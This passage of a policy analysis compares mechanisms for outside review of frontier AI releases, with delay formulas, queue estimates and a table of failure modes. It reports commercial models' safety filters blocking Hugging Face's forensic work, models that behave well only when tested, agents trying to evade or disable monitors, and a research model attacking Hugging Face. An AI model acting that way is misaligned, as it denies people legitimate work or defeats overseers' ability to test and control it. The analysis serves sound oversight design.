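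The column of observed delays is nearly empty because few of these checks have delayed a release by a length of time that outsiders could measure. The figure for GPT-5.6 comes from AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, which reports that OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks after announcing that it was working with the US government on the model's cyber risks. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and didn't expect it to become standard, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

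People have called for cross-lab review more often than labs have tried it. An OpenAI co-founder called for labs to test each other's models when the 2025 exercise came out (TechCrunch, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*), almost a year before Musk did.

The entry for the standards body may change first. In October 2026, the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to carry out its accord with the AI companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, but permitting one would not mean supervising it. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the Force is supposed to coordinate federal work so that America keeps leading in AI. An office with that goal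 may be reluctant to hold back an American model, and an independent board would then matter more. Axios reported that Hassabis envisions a board with a majority of independent members, a detail missing from his essay.

### A worked release

Suppose a lab settles on a release candidate on day 0 and plans to launch it on day 21. These dates, and the review and repair times below, are assumptions for comparing the mechanisms. The delay is the review time R plus the repair time F, minus the planned 21-day gap S, or zero if the result is negative.

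| Review | Delay with nothing to fix | Delay with 14 days of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day review by rival labs | 0 days | 7 days |
| 30-day review by a government or standards body | 9 days | 23 days |
| 30-day review of a checkpoint, begun 30 days early, with a 7-day retest | 0 days | 0 days |

The last row needs a longer formula. Suppose the reviewers receive a checkpoint E days before the release candidate exists, spend R days on it, and then take r days to retest the candidate. They can start the retest once they have finished the early review and received the candidate. The delay is

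**D = max(0, r + F − S, R + r + F − S − E)**

The middle term applies if the reviewers finish the early review before the candidate arrives, and the last term applies if they don't. With R = 30, E = 30 and r = 7, the lab finishes the retest on day 7 and a 14-day fix on day 21, just in time for the launch, so one more day of repairs would delay it by a day.

If the reviewers found nothing to fix, a 16-day head start would be enough. With the 14-day fix, the lab needs all 30 days, and starting earlier would save no time because the retest and the fix already fill the 21 days.

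The formula can overestimate the delay, because an early warning may shorten F. It can also underestimate it. If the reviewers realise only at the end of the retest that the model has changed too much, and begin a new 30-day review, the delay is 16 days without a fix and 30 with one. Both delays are a week longer than if the lab had never shared the checkpoint.

The delay from the US government's review should be measured from the planned start of staged access. If the lab had planned to give partners access on day 14, a full 30-day review would delay them by 16 days. The public would also wait 16 days longer if the lab kept its week of staged access.

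Embedded evaluators and licensed verifiers would not affect this release unless the lab or the government acted on a finding. A pause would delay the release only if it began before the lab finished training.

### How many reviews run at once

If five labs each release a model every 49 days, they release about 37 a year between them. At 30 days per review, a central tester would have about three reviews running at any time.

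Cross-lab review takes more staff. If four rivals each spent 14 days on every model, each lab would do about 30 reviews a year, or about 1.1 at a time on average. The five labs together would need nearly six teams. In return, each model would get a total of 56 days of testing from four teams with different methods.

Three central teams is not many. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, the government could run the assessments itself, and that this could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from scratch. Keeping the tests useful may be the harder part. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

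Models also arrive unevenly, which the average of three doesn't show. Suppose each lab had given its November 2026 flagship to a central tester 21 days before the actual launch. Anthropic would have submitted Claude Fable 5.2 on 19 October, Google would have followed with Gemini 4 Carbon on 20 October, and OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra on 27 October. If the tester had two free teams, it would have finished the first two reviews on 18 and 19 November, nine days after each model's actual launch. OpenAI would have waited 22 days for a team and received its result on 18 December, 31 days after its actual launch.

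The time in the queue, W, simply adds to the delay:

**D = max(0, W + R + F − S)**

The extra 22 days would not have depended on how dangerous OpenAI's model was. Labs might respond by submitting unfinished candidates to get a place in the queue, and reviewers would then spend time on models that were about to change.

A deadline prevents the long wait but shortens the testing. If OpenAI could have launched 30 days after handover even with the review unfinished, it would have released the model on 26 November, nine days late. The tester would have had only eight days with it.

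A permanent shortage of teams is worse than a brief rush. With only two teams, the tester could finish about 24 reviews a year, but 37 models would arrive. After a year, about 13 models would be waiting, and the next one would wait more than six months for its review to start.

### Five failures

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each mechanism would help with five kinds of failure.

| Mechanism | Missed biological capability | Good behaviour only in tests | Harm during internal deployment | Lab does not take part | Warning ignored |
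|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-gating | Some help | Some help | Some help | None | None |
| Contracted testers | Strong, with a biology specialist | Little | None | None | Little |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if the lab assigns it | Strong | Strong | None | Some, if they can publish |
| Licensed verifiers | Indirect | Indirect | Some | Strong for the largest US labs | Strong only in an emergency |
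| Cross-lab review | Some | Some | None | None | Some, through public warnings |
| Government institutes | Strong, if they test for it | Some | Little | Little in the US; EU rules are binding | Little in the US; the EU can order a withdrawal |
| Standards body | Some | Some | None | Strong once tests are compulsory | Strong once tests are compulsory |
| Pause verification | None | None | Some, by limiting risky work | Can find hidden chips | None |
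| Checkpoint sharing | Some, and early | Some | Strong if it covers internal models | None | None |

#### A missed biological capability

Suppose a lab's tests miss that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, perhaps because the testers asked only isolated questions. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may answer the first question safely, then give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context.

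Specialists and government testers with classified knowledge have the best chance of finding such an ability. But the framework the White House finished in August is for testing hacking (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), so it would not help here.

OpenAI's four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would probably miss the ability too, because none of the assignments that ITPro describes concerns biology. Even a tester who looked for the ability might not be able to establish whether the model has it. According to Khan, the field has no agreed methods for evaluating chemical and biological capabilities.

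#### A model that behaves well only in tests

Extra tests of the same kind help little here, because a model that recognises one lab's test may also recognise a rival's or the government's. Reviewers need evidence from outside the tests, and the embedded assessors should get it. Apollo will use training data and records of flagged behaviour to study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. It will also assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training runs.

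The lab's own monitoring could also catch a model that behaves differently in ordinary work. Business Standard reports that in October OpenAI published tests of its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. The recorded incidents are probably the better evidence, since a model might recognise a simulation.

#### Harm during internal deployment

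Reviewers who first see a model as a release candidate see it too late to prevent this failure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to help set technical practices for that stage but doesn't seek to make them compulsory.

Embedded evaluators have the access they need, but they can still miss problems in work they don't examine. METR's two assessments at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. The attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a research model during a capability test, so an evaluator watching only the largest run could have missed it. An evaluator who also checked how much of the company's work was monitored might have noticed the gap in monitoring.

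Internal model transparency would let testers at rival labs examine such a model. But *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, the essay that proposed it, concedes that checking compliance with any rule on internal models would take far more technical capacity than the US government now has.

#### A lab that does not take part

Voluntary checks are least useful for labs that most want to avoid them. Hassabis hopes the prestige of a Frontier Lab designation will attract developers. That might persuade an American startup, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* says it is unclear why foreign labs would submit to US approval, apart from eventual access to the American market. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

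If American models are delayed for long, customers may also move to models that nobody has tested. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* puts China's leading models six to ten months behind American ones and describes them as far cheaper to run. Microsoft was reportedly considering a DeepSeek model for its Copilot assistant.

Compulsory rules can close part of this gap, but banning every untested model would have drawbacks. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems, safety filters on commercial frontier models blocked its forensic work. Its staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could download and run themselves, according to MINT Research (2026).

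#### A warning that is ignored

A lab can release a model despite a warning, or change the standard that the model failed to meet. *AI 177 Part 1* quotes the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, as saying that a new version of xAI's safety framework removed both of its numerical limits on acceptable risk. The change may be unrelated to any particular warning, but outsiders can no longer check a model against those limits.

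So someone else needs the authority to act. Axios reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all proposed bodies that could limit access to systems those bodies judged too dangerous, but according to The Economist, only Anthropic favours a government veto on releases.

The FRONTIER Act, filed in the House in July, would give emergency powers to the Commerce Department. A competing bill, filed the same day by Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give such powers to another agency, according to MINT Research. If both became law, each agency might wait for the other to act.

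If no one can block a release, the threat of paying for the harm has to deter the lab. Khan thinks liability for severe harms would give force to the other duties OpenAI proposes, but OpenAI's blueprint covers liability in only one general principle. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has said the government will turn to law enforcement when necessary, according to La Tercera. Both liability and law enforcement would probably come after the harm.

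### Which checks repeat each other

Contracted testers, rival labs, government institutes and a standards body would all test a nearly finished model in the weeks before launch. This overlap is useful if the reviewers have different skills, tests or access. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it about 6% of the time. But if the lab gives them all a version that refuses the relevant questions, they will tend to fail together, and the chance that all three miss it could stay close to 40%.

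Repeated reviews also delay a release longer when they run one after another. In the worked example, a 14-day review by a rival lab and two separate 30-day reviews would delay the launch by nine days if they ran at the same time, but by 53 days if they ran in sequence.

Assessments of a lab's practices overlap too. The White House accord's outside auditor, the FRONTIER Act's verifier and an auditor certified by the labs' standards body would probably read many of the same documents. One assessor could do much of this work if the requirements matched, but Khan notes that the voluntary commitments, state laws and EU code currently use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats.

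### Which checks complement each other

Embedded evaluators can see internal deployment but can't stop it, so they complement a regulator with legal powers. This works only if the evaluators can report to the regulator without the lab's approval. Checkpoint sharing complements a long review by letting most of the testing happen before the launch period. Contracted specialists can cover dangers, such as biological ones, that a lab leaves out of its embedded evaluators' assignments.

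Pause verification could also support a standards body, because inspectors could provide evidence that labs had slowed down. Hassabis would let his proposed standards body coordinate a slowdown among frontier labs if the danger were serious enough, but he doesn't explain how it would know that they had done so.

Verification could also help enforce the results of model tests. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* proposes separating the data centres that run models for users from those used for research and training. The user-facing centres could run only models on an approved list. If a model had to pass an outside test to get onto the list, a lab could not use those centres to serve a model that had failed.
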